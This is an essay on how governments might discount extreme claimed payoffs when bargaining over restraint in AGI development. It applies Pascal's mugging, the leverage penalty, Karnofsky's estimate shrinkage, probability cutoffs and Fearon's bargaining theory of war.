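# Discounting extreme claimed payoffs in negotiations over strategic technology

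## The state that says no offer is enough, and Pascal's mugger

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI systems that can do valuable work at or above human level, over a broad range of tasks and with some autonomy. Most of the definitions in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) come down to that. The volume collects papers for the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House on a possible race between the United States and China to build such systems. One way to avoid a race would be an agreement under which a state gives up or delays its own work on AGI. A state that signs gives up its ability to go on developing the technology (its AGI option), and the price of restraint is what it must get in return.

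It is hard to know how much to offer a state that says AGI would be worth almost anything to it, because it would bring lasting military superiority, say, or command of the world economy. Even if such a payoff is unlikely, it makes every offer look small. The same arithmetic appears in a philosophical puzzle called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so huge that even a minute chance of it seems to outweigh the loss. Most people think the man should have kept his wallet. If the state's claim works in the same way, the other governments might be right to ignore it, or at least to discount it steeply. The two cases are alike, but they differ in several ways that affect how much discounting can help.

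### The bargain

In a negotiation over AGI, one state, the claimant, says that AGI would be worth *V* to it and that its probability of achieving AGI is *p*. Another state or group of states, the counterparty, must decide what to offer for restraint. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. If failure is worth nothing, pursuing AGI has an expected value of *pV*, and a claimant that reasons by expected value will ask for at least that much.

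In an invented example where *p* is one in ten and *V* is $10 trillion, the price is $1 trillion, which a coalition of rich states could conceivably raise over some years. If *V* is $10 quadrillion, the price is $1 quadrillion, several times what the whole world produces in a year. The counterparty can insist on a lower *p*, but the claimant can offset this by raising *V*. If *p* is one in a million, claiming that AGI is worth a sextillion dollars brings the price back to $1 quadrillion. For every probability above zero, some *V* takes the price past any feasible offer. A near-infinite claim is one that is finite but large enough to act like infinity in this multiplication.

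The claimant's asking price differs from the lowest price it would accept. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), a paper on language models that haggle, gives the standard definition of a reservation price: the highest price a buyer will pay, or the lowest a seller will accept. Each side knows only its own. A deal is possible only if the seller's reservation price is no higher than the buyer's, and the two sides must negotiate to find out whether it is. Here the claimant is the seller, and it is selling restraint. The counterparty hears the asking price but wants to know the reservation price.

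In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why the two may be far apart. He asked why rational governments ever go to war, since both sides lose something by fighting and some settlement should therefore leave both better off. Part of his answer is that a state may later have reason to break its promises. The other part is that leaders have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it to get a better deal.

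In Fearon's model, one state chooses how much to demand without knowing how much the other would concede before it fought. Suppose the other state can announce, without penalty, which interests it would fight for. If the first state demanded less after a tough announcement, every state, resolute or not, would do best to make the toughest announcement available, and the first state would learn nothing from it. Fearon shows that unless the first state picks among demands at random, it makes the same demand whatever the other announces, and the risk of war is the same as if the other had said nothing. Such an announcement is cheap talk, a statement that a state can make without penalty and that nobody can check. The reasoning applies almost unchanged to AGI. If a counterparty conceded more to states that named a higher *V*, every state would name a very high *V*, and the number would carry no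 information about any of them.

An announcement can regain some weight if the state backs it with an action that a less determined state might be unwilling to take. Fearon's examples are building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops in a foreign land, and creating a domestic political penalty for backing down. Repetition can also help if the same parties meet often enough in similar circumstances for a reputation to be worth protecting. Fearon allows that cheap talk sometimes affects a bargain, for instance by signalling that a party is ready to negotiate seriously. A bare statement that AGI is beyond price does none of these things.

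A claimant may go further and say that no offer would be enough. Fearon calls this issue indivisibility and finds it the least compelling of his three explanations for war. He argues that the issues states bargain over usually have many parts, and that states can typically offer side-payments or link one issue to another. When an issue does seem impossible to divide, he attributes this to domestic politics and similar mechanisms rather than to the issue itself. AGI also seems divisible, since a state can delay a technology as well as renounce it.

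### The mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality, set out and named the puzzle in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. The name recalls Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of an infinite heavenly reward makes belief in God the better bet. Yudkowsky wanted a version without infinities. He began from Solomonoff induction, which formalizes the preference for simple hypotheses. It gives each hypothesis a prior probability (a probability before any evidence) that shrinks exponentially with the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Only the length of the program counts, and a very short program can specify a very large number.

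Yudkowsky used a notation of repeated arrows to show how large a claimed payoff can be. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes, each one the exponent of the one below, with 7,625,597,484,987 layers. 3↑↑↑↑3 takes the operation one level further. In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers "from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The story is complicated, so its prior probability is tiny, but not nearly tiny enough to offset a number that large. Yudkowsky imagines a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction still gives more or less 3↑↑↑↑3.

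Anyone who followed the rule strictly would have to pay. Yudkowsky was concerned about an AI built to follow it, because a program that computes expected values exactly would not dismiss the stranger as a person would. He wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, and that he had no satisfactory solution. In the comments on the post, one reader argued that even somebody who really could kill on that scale would benefit from overstating his powers by a factor of ten or a hundred and asking for more money, which is the incentive to misrepresent that Fearon describes. Another replied that this does not solve the problem, because even near-certainty that the stranger is lying leaves a small probability that he is not, and multiplying it by the claimed number of deaths still favors paying.

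Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a three-page dialogue in the journal *Analysis*, turned the threat into an offer. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to bring back double the value of Pascal's wallet tomorrow, or ten times its value, if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal declines. When asked how likely the mugger is to keep his word, he suggests one in a thousand, and the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal reasonably replies that the wallet holds 10 livres, and that while there might be a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting 100 livres back, he thinks the chance of getting 20,000 is much lower.

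The mugger then claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can deliver any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the probability that he has this power at one in a quadrillion, and the probability that he both has it and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. Pascal's 10 livres are worth one happy day to him, which the mugger calls 1 Util. A promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days therefore has an expected value of 1 Util, which would make the exchange fair. The mugger instead offers 1,000 quadrillion days, which have an expected value of 100 Utils. Subtracting the 1 Util Pascal gives up leaves a surplus of 99, or "nearly 100 Utils" in the mugger's words. Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

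In the dialogue, Pascal agrees to some strong assumptions. His utility has no upper limit, 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, and he neither dislikes risk nor cares less about later days than earlier ones. Someone who thinks there is a limit to how much any outcome could be worth can refuse the mugger's offer once the probability is low enough. A government could set such a limit on the value of its own gains, but it would have a harder time imposing the same limit on another government's.

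### A credence that falls as the promise grows

Peter Baumann's reply, *Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009), appeared in the same issue of *Analysis*. It begins with a children's game in which you name a number, I name a number, and the higher one wins. Nobody would agree to go first. The next game is equivalent: you name *n*, I name *m*, and I win if *m* times 1/*n* is greater than 1. Bostrom's Pascal is playing this game. He names his credence, the mugger then names the reward, and the mugger wins because he goes second. Baumann denies that Pascal has any single credence to name, because the probability that a stranger will keep a promise depends on what he promises. A promise of a thousand dollars and a dinner deserves lower credence than a promise of ten dollars and a coffee. Baumann observes that Pascal made this point about the 20,000 livres and the mugger did not object.

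The blog post *Pascal's mugging and the order of quantification* gives the same reply in logical form. The mugger's argument assumes that for every probability, some payoff is large enough to outweigh it. This assumption fails if the probability depends on the payoff, because nobody can then fix the probability before knowing the payoff.

It is easy to accept that credence should fall as the promised payoff grows, but whether the mugger succeeds depends on how fast it falls. If *p*(*x*) is the credence that a promise of size *x* will be kept, the promise has an expected value of *x* times *p*(*x*). If *p*(*x*) falls in proportion to 1/*x*, or faster, a bigger promise has no greater expected value. If it falls more slowly, say as one over the square root of *x*, the expected value still grows without limit, and the mugger only has to name a larger number. Baumann's examples support a decline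 but don't establish its rate.

*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the mugger would deliver any reward by the same means, magic. Pascal's doubt is about whether the magic exists, so it should not grow much as the promised reward gets larger. One commenter replied that the odds do depend on the promise, because even someone who puts them at one in 10^30 for *any* promise would expect the mugger to manage a card trick about eight times in ten. But a card trick needs no magic. For rewards that only magic can supply, the objection stands at least in part, because once the magic is granted, a thousandfold increase in the reward need not mean a thousandfold drop in credence.

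In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023), Avram Hiller and Ali Hasan continue Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal refuses to quote odds until he hears the reward, so the mugger asks him for a formula instead. Pascal offers 1/(10^6 × (*x* + 1,000)) as the chance of getting *x* days of bliss, which keeps the expected value of any promise below a millionth of a day. The mugger then says his boss has assured him that, for any offer of *x* days, 2^*x* colleagues are silently making the same one. The expected value now grows without limit as *x* increases, even after Pascal divides it by 1,000 quadrillion because he doubts the claim. Pascal can fix the formula by putting 2^*x* into the denominator, but the mugger objects that Pascal is choosing his probabilities to protect his wallet.

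A counterparty that chooses its discount only after hearing the claim is open to the same retort, so it would do better to have a rule with some independent justification. One candidate, the leverage penalty, lowers a hypothesis's prior probability in proportion to the unusual influence it gives one actor. Another treats outcomes below some small probability as impossible. Hiller and Hasan prefer a different answer, which they call "many muggers". A tiny chance of a great reward can be weighed against the many other rewards, equally great and equally unlikely, that nobody has mentioned and that one might receive by choosing otherwise. A simpler version of this argument applies to diplomacy. A commenter on the 2010 post observed that whoever pays one mugger on these grounds must pay anyone who uses the same words. A state that paid for restraint according to the size of the claim would soon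 hear similar claims from others.

### Where the state differs from the mugger

The mugger promises the reward to his victim, whereas a state that calls its AGI option priceless is talking about a reward for itself. Pascal has to weigh 1,000 quadrillion happy days because they would be his. The counterparty gets none of *V*, so its own expected-value calculation doesn't oblige it to pay *pV*. It has to estimate the least that the claimant would really accept, and *V* matters only as evidence of that. By Fearon's argument, costless evidence of this sort should leave the estimate about where it was before the claimant spoke. The counterparty may still believe, on other grounds, that the option is worth a great deal.

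An example with invented numbers shows how the counterparty might then choose an offer. Suppose restraint is worth 100 to the counterparty, which thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the claimant would settle for 20 and a 0.4 probability that it would take no less than 70. An offer of 20 leaves a gain of 80 if accepted, for an expected gain of 48. An offer of 70 is always accepted and leaves a gain of 30. The lower offer is better, despite a 40 per cent chance of no agreement, as long as the probability that the claimant would settle for 20 is above three in eight. Fearon's states face the same trade-off, since a larger demand brings more if the other side gives way but raises the risk of war. The calculation is the same whether the claimant announced a price of 500 or 5 quadrillion.

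The comparison with the mugger is most misleading about probability, where it makes the counterparty's position look stronger than it is. Pascal was dealing with a probability of one in 10 quadrillion. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage forecasts that AI will be capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. That is one person's bold forecast, but a government that thinks he is wrong by decades will still hold a probability that it can write as an ordinary percentage, so a rule for ignoring minute probabilities would not apply.

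Baumann's reply applies to only one of the two probabilities inside *p*, however, because AGI may arrive without bringing *V* to the state that claims it. The claimant can use the mechanism objection here and say that a single technology would deliver growth, weapons and science together. That has some force for moderate payoffs, but the extreme ones also require that rivals fail to catch up and that the lead turn into lasting power over states able to resist. Suppose AGI has a probability of one half, the claimant has an even chance of getting there well ahead of others, and such a lead has a one-in-ten chance of becoming permanent dominance. The probability of the grand payoff is then 2.5 per cent. This twentyfold discount on the headline figure is well worth insisting on, but it does not help against a near-infinite *V*, because the claimant can claim a *V* twenty times larger. The counterparty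 then has to fall back on the previous point, that *V* does not determine what the counterparty owes.

When a claimant sincerely believes its claim, the counterparty's discounting doesn't change the claimant's reservation price. In Fearon's example, two states bargain over $100, and going to war instead would cost each of them $20. If each is certain that it would win, each values war at $80 and will accept no less in a settlement, so no split of the $100 satisfies both. If both think the odds are even, each values war at $30, and any split that gives each at least that much would work. Two states that are each sure of winning a race to AGI are in the same position as the first pair, even if neither is lying. Fearon adds that fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement points to private information or to limits in how people reason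 about complicated things. New evidence might bring the estimates together, but refusing to believe the claim would not.

His case from July 1914 shows how such a refusal can be dangerous. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight because they knew that Russia had a reason to exaggerate. Three days earlier their state secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Their inference was a sensible one to draw from cheap talk, but Russia went to war.

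Even a sincere claimant may have a reservation price well below *pV*, because without an agreement it faces a race rather than simply collecting its gamble. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying AI restraint, models two governments that each choose to pause or to advance. Each government values survival and places an additional value on control. Its payoff from each outcome is the value it would have if it survived, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, minus costs. Catastrophe is least likely when both pause. In the model each country prefers mutual restraint to mutual advance, so on its assumptions a claimant choosing between a mutual pause that held and a mutual race would need no payment to pause. But without monitoring neither can count on such a pause, because each does better to advance whatever the other does, so what a claimant asks for may partly reflect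 its distrust. A state that put an enormous value on control and felt certain of winning might not share the model's preference for mutual restraint, and its high asking price would then be genuine.

The counterparty often can't treat *V* as the claimant's concern alone, as it has been able to so far. If the claimant's gain comes at the counterparty's expense, *V* measures something the counterparty stands to lose, so it re-enters the counterparty's own calculation. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), a proposal for regulating the race, describes the public rhetoric of both Washington and Beijing as geopolitical competition with a zero-sum component. Rhetoric is also easy to produce, but there are structural reasons to expect a zero-sum component. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of rivals who choose when to deploy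 AGI, the outcome depends on the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second. Each rival has reason to deploy early, despite the risk, when that share is close to zero, but the incentive to get in first disappears when the two split the prize equally.

In the winner-takes-all case, the counterparty is closer to Yudkowsky's man with five dollars, who faces a harm that grows with the other party's power, than to Bostrom's Pascal, who is tempted by a promise. Against such threats, the 2010 post recommends committing in advance to ignore blackmail and accept only trades that benefit both sides. This works on a mugger, who threatens people only to get paid. But a state that builds AGI for its own sake will keep building it whether or not anyone rewards the threat, so a counterparty that has committed to ignoring the threat will still bear the loss.

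The counterparty can lose no more than it has, which limits the damage an extreme claim can do. However large the claimant says its own gain *V* would be, avoiding a 2.5 per cent chance of losing everything is worth 2.5 per cent of everything to the counterparty, which is a very large but finite sum. (A government that counted the whole future of its people as part of what it had would be open to mugging again.) Even the 2.5 per cent figure may be too high, because the outcome that would cost the counterparty everything faces the most obstacles. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI will not free any state from mutual vulnerability to nuclear weapons. A disarming first strike or a perfect defence would be enormously complex and impossible to test in the real world, and a defender could answer with decoys, randomisation, air-gapped systems or other means of delivery.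 Even a state with a massive economic and conventional lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

If he is right, a nuclear-armed counterparty has much less to fear from the claimant's success than talk of total victory implies, and should offer less. A counterparty with neither nuclear weapons nor an ally that can protect it has no such reassurance. Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right, so fear that a rival is close to a disarming strike could prompt an attack even if no such strike is possible. The post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two mechanisms to this danger and puts more weight on broken promises than on private information. A claimant that talks up its AGI option to get a better offer for restraint therefore runs a risk that the mugger did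 not, that the other side will believe the claim and decide it would lose less by attacking than by accepting the claimant's terms.

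## A penalty for claims of unusual influence

A counterparty that chooses its discount after hearing the claim cannot easily show that it acted out of more than financial self-interest. The leverage penalty would give it a reason for the discount that it could state beforehand. The economist Robin Hanson suggested the idea in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 post. He proposed assuming that when people claim to be able to harm a vast number of others, the claim is only weakly related to whether they can.

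The essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* estimates the odds of meeting a mugger who could really harm 20 quadrillion people. Someone in that position could affect more lives than Napoleon, Stalin and Alexander the Great combined, while the 20 quadrillion potential victims would have no such influence. The chance of being that one person is therefore something like one in 20 quadrillion, which offsets the size of the threat.

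### How the number cancels

Yudkowsky developed this idea at length in 2013. Suppose a hypothesis implies that *N* people exist and that one of them makes a decision that settles the fate of all the others. Somebody who could equally well be any of the *N* has a 1/*N* chance of being the decider. If one life is worth *v*, the decision is worth *N* times *v*, so its expected value is *v*. A mugger who names a larger *N* raises the stakes and lowers the probability by the same factor.

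Evidence changes the result by an amount that depends on its likelihood ratio, *L*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes's theorem updates a prior probability of 1/*N* to *L*/(*L* + *N* − 1). When *L* is much smaller than *N*, this is about *L*/*N*, so the decision has an expected value of about *L* times *v*, regardless of *N*. When *L* is much larger than *N*, the probability is close to 1 and the expected value is close to the full stakes.

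In Yudkowsky's illustration, the mugger opens a gap in the sky edged with blue fire. His listener would have put the chance of seeing this below one in a billion, so he multiplies his tiny probability that the mugger's claim is true by a billion. He calculates that paying five dollars would now save a billion lives in expectation, and he pays. He would also have paid if the mugger had claimed to control vastly more lives, because the result depends only on the billion.

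Reducing the probability in exact proportion to *N* gives the same answer whether a promise is made whole or in parts. Reducing it faster, to be safe, would let someone get around the penalty by splitting the promise. In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, a mugger who would have asked for $20 asks for a penny instead and says that he will do so 2,000 times. Under a steeper penalty, the smaller promise attached to each penny can be worth accepting even though the same promises added together are not, so the mugger gets his $20. A state could do something similar by selling restraint a year at a time and attaching a modest claim to each year.

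Yudkowsky thought that a proportional penalty was not enough on its own. Someone who assigns a probability of exactly 1/*N* to a promise of *N* lives for five dollars is still buying one expected life for five dollars. Worse, every larger promise adds another expected life, so the sum over all possible promises has no finite value. Yudkowsky therefore combined the leverage penalty with the older penalty for complexity.

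### When the sky opens

Applied strictly, the penalty can make a person reject even very strong evidence. Yudkowsky imagines a man whom the mugger offers a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10^100 zeros). The man gives the offer a probability of one in a googolplex of being real, and he keeps to it even when the sky opens. He would need roughly 10^100 bits of evidence to change his mind, and his eyes supply about a million bits a second. Even a sight that seemed to prove the mugger's claim would more probably come from his neurons misfiring. A few days later, a colleague at his physics institute shows him simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. He tells her the equations must be wrong, because they also imply that our descendants could create a googolplex of people, which would give people on Earth now influence over all of them.

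Yudkowsky had a good answer for stakes no larger than the universe we can see. He assumed a round figure of 10^80 centuries of future life and divided responsibility for it among the 100 billion humans who have ever lived. The chance of being one of those humans is then about 10^-68. Overcoming that improbability takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and a person gets more than that from looking around a room, if the room is real. Most of the improbability lies in being an early inhabitant of Earth, and people have excellent evidence that they are.

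Yudkowsky was less sure about numbers like a googolplex. The man who pays because the sky opened behaves sensibly, but he still believes that the mugger is almost certainly lying, and this made Yudkowsky nervous. He preferred to reconsider the prior. If he had put a hypothesis at one in a quadrillion and then saw evidence favoring it by a billion to one, he would conclude that the original estimate had been a mistake rather than settle on one in a million. The mugger has to produce the evidence, though, and asking his victim to imagine it is not enough. Yudkowsky admitted that revising the prior this way was logically incoherent, but defended it as reasonable for a mind with limited computing power. Hanson commented that Yudkowsky had understood him, and that he expected new scenarios to upset the apparent solution before long.

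One critic denied that anybody holds such a prior. Suppose the mugger makes the sky open, then adds that if he is telling the truth, some other unlikely statement is also true. Suppose too that you can bet on that statement with a third party. Most people would treat his remark as information and look for favourable odds, but someone who really put the mugger's honesty at one in a googolplex would ignore it. The critic also argued that promising to reconsider later does not help. If you know that seeing the sky open would raise your probability that the mugger is honest to one in a thousand, and you put the chance of its opening at one in a trillion, your probability must already be at least one in a quadrillion.

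The critic instead argued that people refuse because they don't value outcomes in proportion to the number of lives. Nearly everyone would choose a certain future of 10^100 happy people over a one-in-ten chance of 10^102 with extinction otherwise, although the gamble has ten times the expected number of lives. The follow-up, *More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, adds that the leverage argument gives no reason for the expected population to be finite. If value is proportional to population, the expected value therefore does not converge, just as the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 and so on has no sum.

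These objections matter when *N* is astronomically large, so a counterparty facing a few rival states can set most of them aside. The question about the prior remains, though, and a government that announces a tiny probability should be ready to say what evidence would change it.

In another reply, the writer says he would also refuse to pay until the sky opened, but mainly because of incentives. Bare claims are free to make, so paying for them would attract more people making them, just as robbers would carry bananas if victims handed over money at the sight of one. Opening the sky costs more than five dollars, so a policy of paying for it does not invite imitators. He separates the leverage penalty into a policy of not rewarding people for saying larger numbers and ordinary Bayesian caution about claims of great influence. On this view, a number from a calculation others can check deserves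 attention that a number on a pamphlet does not.

Yudkowsky objected that, without a true probability penalty, the remote chance of a googolplex payoff would outweigh any worry about encouraging liars. He seems right about a mugger whose promises have no limit. But a counterparty in an arms negotiation can lose no more than everything it has, so the harm of encouraging other states to exaggerate is not negligible compared with the stakes. The incentive argument therefore works better for states than for the mugger's victim. It is also consistent with Fearon's analysis of cheap talk, in which an announcement that everybody would make carries no information.

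### Counting the rivals

The penalty helps in judging whether a claim is true. It does not help predict what the claimant would accept, because a government certain of its destiny will not apply the penalty to itself. It is useful mainly when the claimant's gain would be the counterparty's loss and the counterparty wants to estimate the probability of that loss.

One claim of unusual influence is that AGI would let one state dominate all the others. If at most one state can do this and, without further evidence, each of *N* states is equally likely to be the one, then the larger *N* is, the more sceptical the counterparty starts out.

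| Group from which the dominant actor comes | *N* | Starting chance for one member | Evidence needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-runners in AI | 2 or 3 | 1 in 2 or 1 in 3 | none, or 2 to 1 |
| All states | about 195 | 1 in 195 | 194 to 1 |
| Everyone alive | about 8 billion | 1 in 8 billion | 8 billion to 1 |
| All future centuries of life, on Yudkowsky's round figure | 10^80 | 1 in 10^80 | 10^80 to 1 |

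A counterparty could justify nearly any discount by choosing which row of the table to start from, but facts that anybody can check move a claimant up the table. A head of government starts as one person in 8 billion, and any newspaper confirms that he leads one of 195 states. Suppose that any state destined to dominate through AI would already be among the top three developers. Two of the other 194 states are also in the top three, so his state is 97 times more likely to be in that group if it is the destined one than if it is not. Its presence there raises its chance of being the destined one from 1 in 195 to 1 in 3, the same figure a counterparty gets by starting with the three front-runners.

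If the counterparty starts from 1 in 195 and leaves out the evidence, its estimate for a leading AI power will be too low by a factor of 65. Even at that estimate, the risk is too high to ignore. The post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives one in a million as a level of risk that people routinely prevent or insure against, and 1 in 195 is about 5,000 times as high.

A counterparty can also apply the penalty twice. The earlier estimate of a 2.5 per cent chance of permanent dominance already included an even chance that the claimant would arrive well ahead of its rivals, which is the leverage penalty for two front-runners, so dividing again by 195 would be an error. The penalty also applies only to which state would dominate if one did. Whether AGI would let any state dominate is a separate question, on which Fearon's doubts about escaping nuclear retaliation matter more than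 the number of competitors. If the chance that anyone can dominate is one in ten, a claimant with a one-in-three chance of being first has a one-in-thirty chance of dominating.

The penalty seems to apply to the counterparty's beliefs even though the counterparty is not the one with the supposed influence. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post considered the same issue for passers-by who overhear the mugger and have no leverage themselves. The commenter imagined a lottery on an enormous planet, where a few pranksters dress up as lottery officials and steal winners' identity cards. When a man comes to a winner's door, she and the crowd around her should doubt him equally, because their doubts depend on how many pranksters there are for each real official. For states, *N* becomes the number of governments that would make the claim whether or not it was true. If three governments each say that AGI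 will bring them dominance and only one can be right, the claims are true at most one time in three. If a reward for such claims led all 195 governments to make them, the claim alone would give each at most a 1 in 195 chance of being right.

The penalty should also depend on how many people share the influence. According to *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, a strict 1/*N* rule would start humanity with odds of one in hundreds of billions or worse of being able to do anything about global warming, since so many future people depend on the result, which does seem absurd. Yudkowsky's version instead divides by the number of people affected per person who decides. The 8 billion people now alive would make the decision together, so if it affects a trillion people, the starting odds are 1 in 125, which evidence about the climate can readily overcome. By the same reasoning, a coalition that claims joint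 influence over the future deserves a smaller penalty than a single state that claims sole control of it.

### Dominance and ownership of the future

A claimant might say that AGI would bring it control of the whole future. Suppose, for illustration, that civilisation has a thousand centuries ahead of it, and that some power might gain permanent control in any one of them. Without evidence about which century it will be, a front-runner's 1 in 3 chance of winning becomes a 1 in 3,000 chance of permanent control. If each century of control is worth the same, a thousand centuries at a thousandth of the probability add about as much expected value as one more century of dominance at the original odds. The counterparty therefore has little reason to raise its offer much when the claimant says its control would last forever.

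The claimant can rightly argue, as Yudkowsky does, that early inhabitants of Earth have unusual influence and that we have good evidence of being among them. It could add that something that can happen only once may well happen at the first opportunity. But being early shows at most that somebody could gain lasting control. It does not show that AGI will confer that control, or that no later rival, invention or revolt could take it back. Nobody can supply evidence of that before the event, so most of the penalty for claiming to own the future remains, whereas checkable facts have largely offset the penalty for claiming to dominate the present.

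A claimant can also raise *V* without claiming to influence more people. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined a man on television who promises an enormous number of years of happiness to each person who pays him. The number of people affected stays small, so a penalty that counts people does little. A government that says national greatness is beyond price similarly claims intense feeling, not influence over many people. The counterparty has to answer that claim with the earlier point that the claimant's feelings create no debt and matter only as evidence of what it would accept.

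### Shrinking a rough estimate

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, arrived at a different kind of discount by thinking about charities. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he argued that a rough estimate should be adjusted towards what one expected beforehand, and that rougher estimates should be adjusted more. His example is the website BeerAdvocate, which in effect gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three real five-star reviews then scores about 3.97, and one with a hundred scores about 4.88.

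Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. The prior is normal (bell-shaped), with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the estimate *X* has a normal error with standard deviation *s*. The adjusted estimate is the average of 0 and *X*, each weighted by the inverse of its variance, or *X*/(1 + *s*²). Karnofsky supposed that a mugger's claim is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2*X*, so he set *s* equal to *X*. The adjusted estimate is then *X*/(1 + *X*²).

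A claim of 1 then shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. The unit is the spread of payoffs one would have expected before hearing the claim. If a counterparty thought that strategic technologies typically gained or lost a state around $1 trillion, an unsupported claim of $10 trillion would count for about $100 billion, and one of $100 trillion for about $10 billion. Under the leverage penalty a bigger claim adds nothing, whereas here it hurts the claimant. Under a flat discount, a bigger claim still counts for more. Somebody who thinks a claim is 99.99 per cent likely to be worthless still credits it with 0.0001*X*, which grows without limit as *X* does.

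The result depends heavily on letting the error grow with the claim. If the error stayed at 3, a claim of 10 would shrink to 1 and a claim of 100 to 10, so exaggerating would again raise the adjusted estimate. For a number without supporting evidence, an error as large as the number seems fair, or even generous. Karnofsky also had practical reasons to distrust published figures. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports major problems in one of the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness estimates for aid.

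In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that estimates should move towards the prior. For example, someone who scores 150 on one IQ test should expect a lower score on the next. But he thought that the mugger's case did not follow a normal or log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithm is normal), though he did not explain why. Karnofsky replied that he found such distributions more reasonable there than Ord did, and that most of his own argument did not depend on them.

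The claim that larger promises deserve less does depend on assumptions like these. Under a normal prior, the chance of a payoff above 10 is less than one in 10^23, and the chance of one above 100 has more than two thousand zeros after the decimal point. Under the Cauchy distribution, a standard fat-tailed prior, the chance of exceeding a large value falls only in inverse proportion to the value, to about 3 per cent at 10 and 0.3 per cent at 100. With that prior, and an error still as large as the claim, a claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.9 and a claim of 100 to about 0.95. The size of the claim then makes little difference, as under the leverage penalty, because the probability falls as fast as the payoff rises. If the tail is fatter still, with a chance that falls as one over the square root of the payoff, the adjusted value rises with the claim, and the mugger can again gain by promising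 more.

A fat-tailed prior also allows good evidence to change the estimate. Suppose careful measurement puts a payoff at 100, with an error of only 10. Someone with the normal prior would still estimate about 1, as stubbornly as the man under the open sky, while someone with the Cauchy prior would estimate about 98. The fat-tailed prior seems the better guess for technology, because most inventions change the balance of power very little and a few, such as nuclear weapons, change it enormously. A counterparty with a normal prior will correctly dismiss most extreme claims but badly underestimate the rare one that is true.

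The choice of prior is as open to dispute as the choice of *N*. Another commenter, David Barry, took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed it came from the top 5 per cent of charities. The prior expectation is about $4,500 per life if the middle 95 per cent of charities span four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, and about $260 if they span one. Two governments could disagree just as widely about how much strategic technologies usually deliver. Karnofsky conceded that reference classes are debatable and that he often trusted his intuition over a formula.

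Karnofsky had another reason for shrinking rough estimates. If donors gave to whichever charity had the highest estimate, charities would announce high-value programmes and disclose nothing that might lower their estimates. A claimant whose counterparty shrinks its claims has the opposite incentive. Under Karnofsky's formula, raising an unsupported claim from 10 to 100 cuts its adjusted value from 0.1 to 0.01, while keeping the claim at 10 and reducing its error from 10 to 1 raises the adjusted value to 5.

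## Ignoring very small probabilities

Karnofsky's adjustment and the leverage penalty both leave an extreme claim with some weight. A simpler rule, which philosophers call probability discounting, gives no weight to any outcome whose probability is below a cutoff. A counterparty could announce its cutoff before talks began, then tell a claimant that a one-in-a-billion chance of ruling the world counts for nothing, whatever ruling the world is worth. This would stop the mugger, but it is much less useful against a state, whose claimed payoff may be unlikely but still far more likely than one in a billion.

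### Where to put the cutoff

Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) traces the idea of ignoring very small probabilities to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who was trying to make sense of a gambling game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and receives $2 if that took one toss, $4 if two, $8 if three, and so on. Every possible length of game adds $1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. If the player ignores every result with a probability below one in 10,000, only games of up to 13 tosses count, and the game is worth about $13.

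In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring probabilities below one in 10,000. That was the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day, which he thought reasonable people ignore. Condorcet preferred a cutoff of one in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within 24 hours, because he thought nobody worries about that difference. Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero regardless of the payoff. His cutoff is about one in 2 quadrillion, because he assumes that a fair coin will not land tails fifty times in a row.

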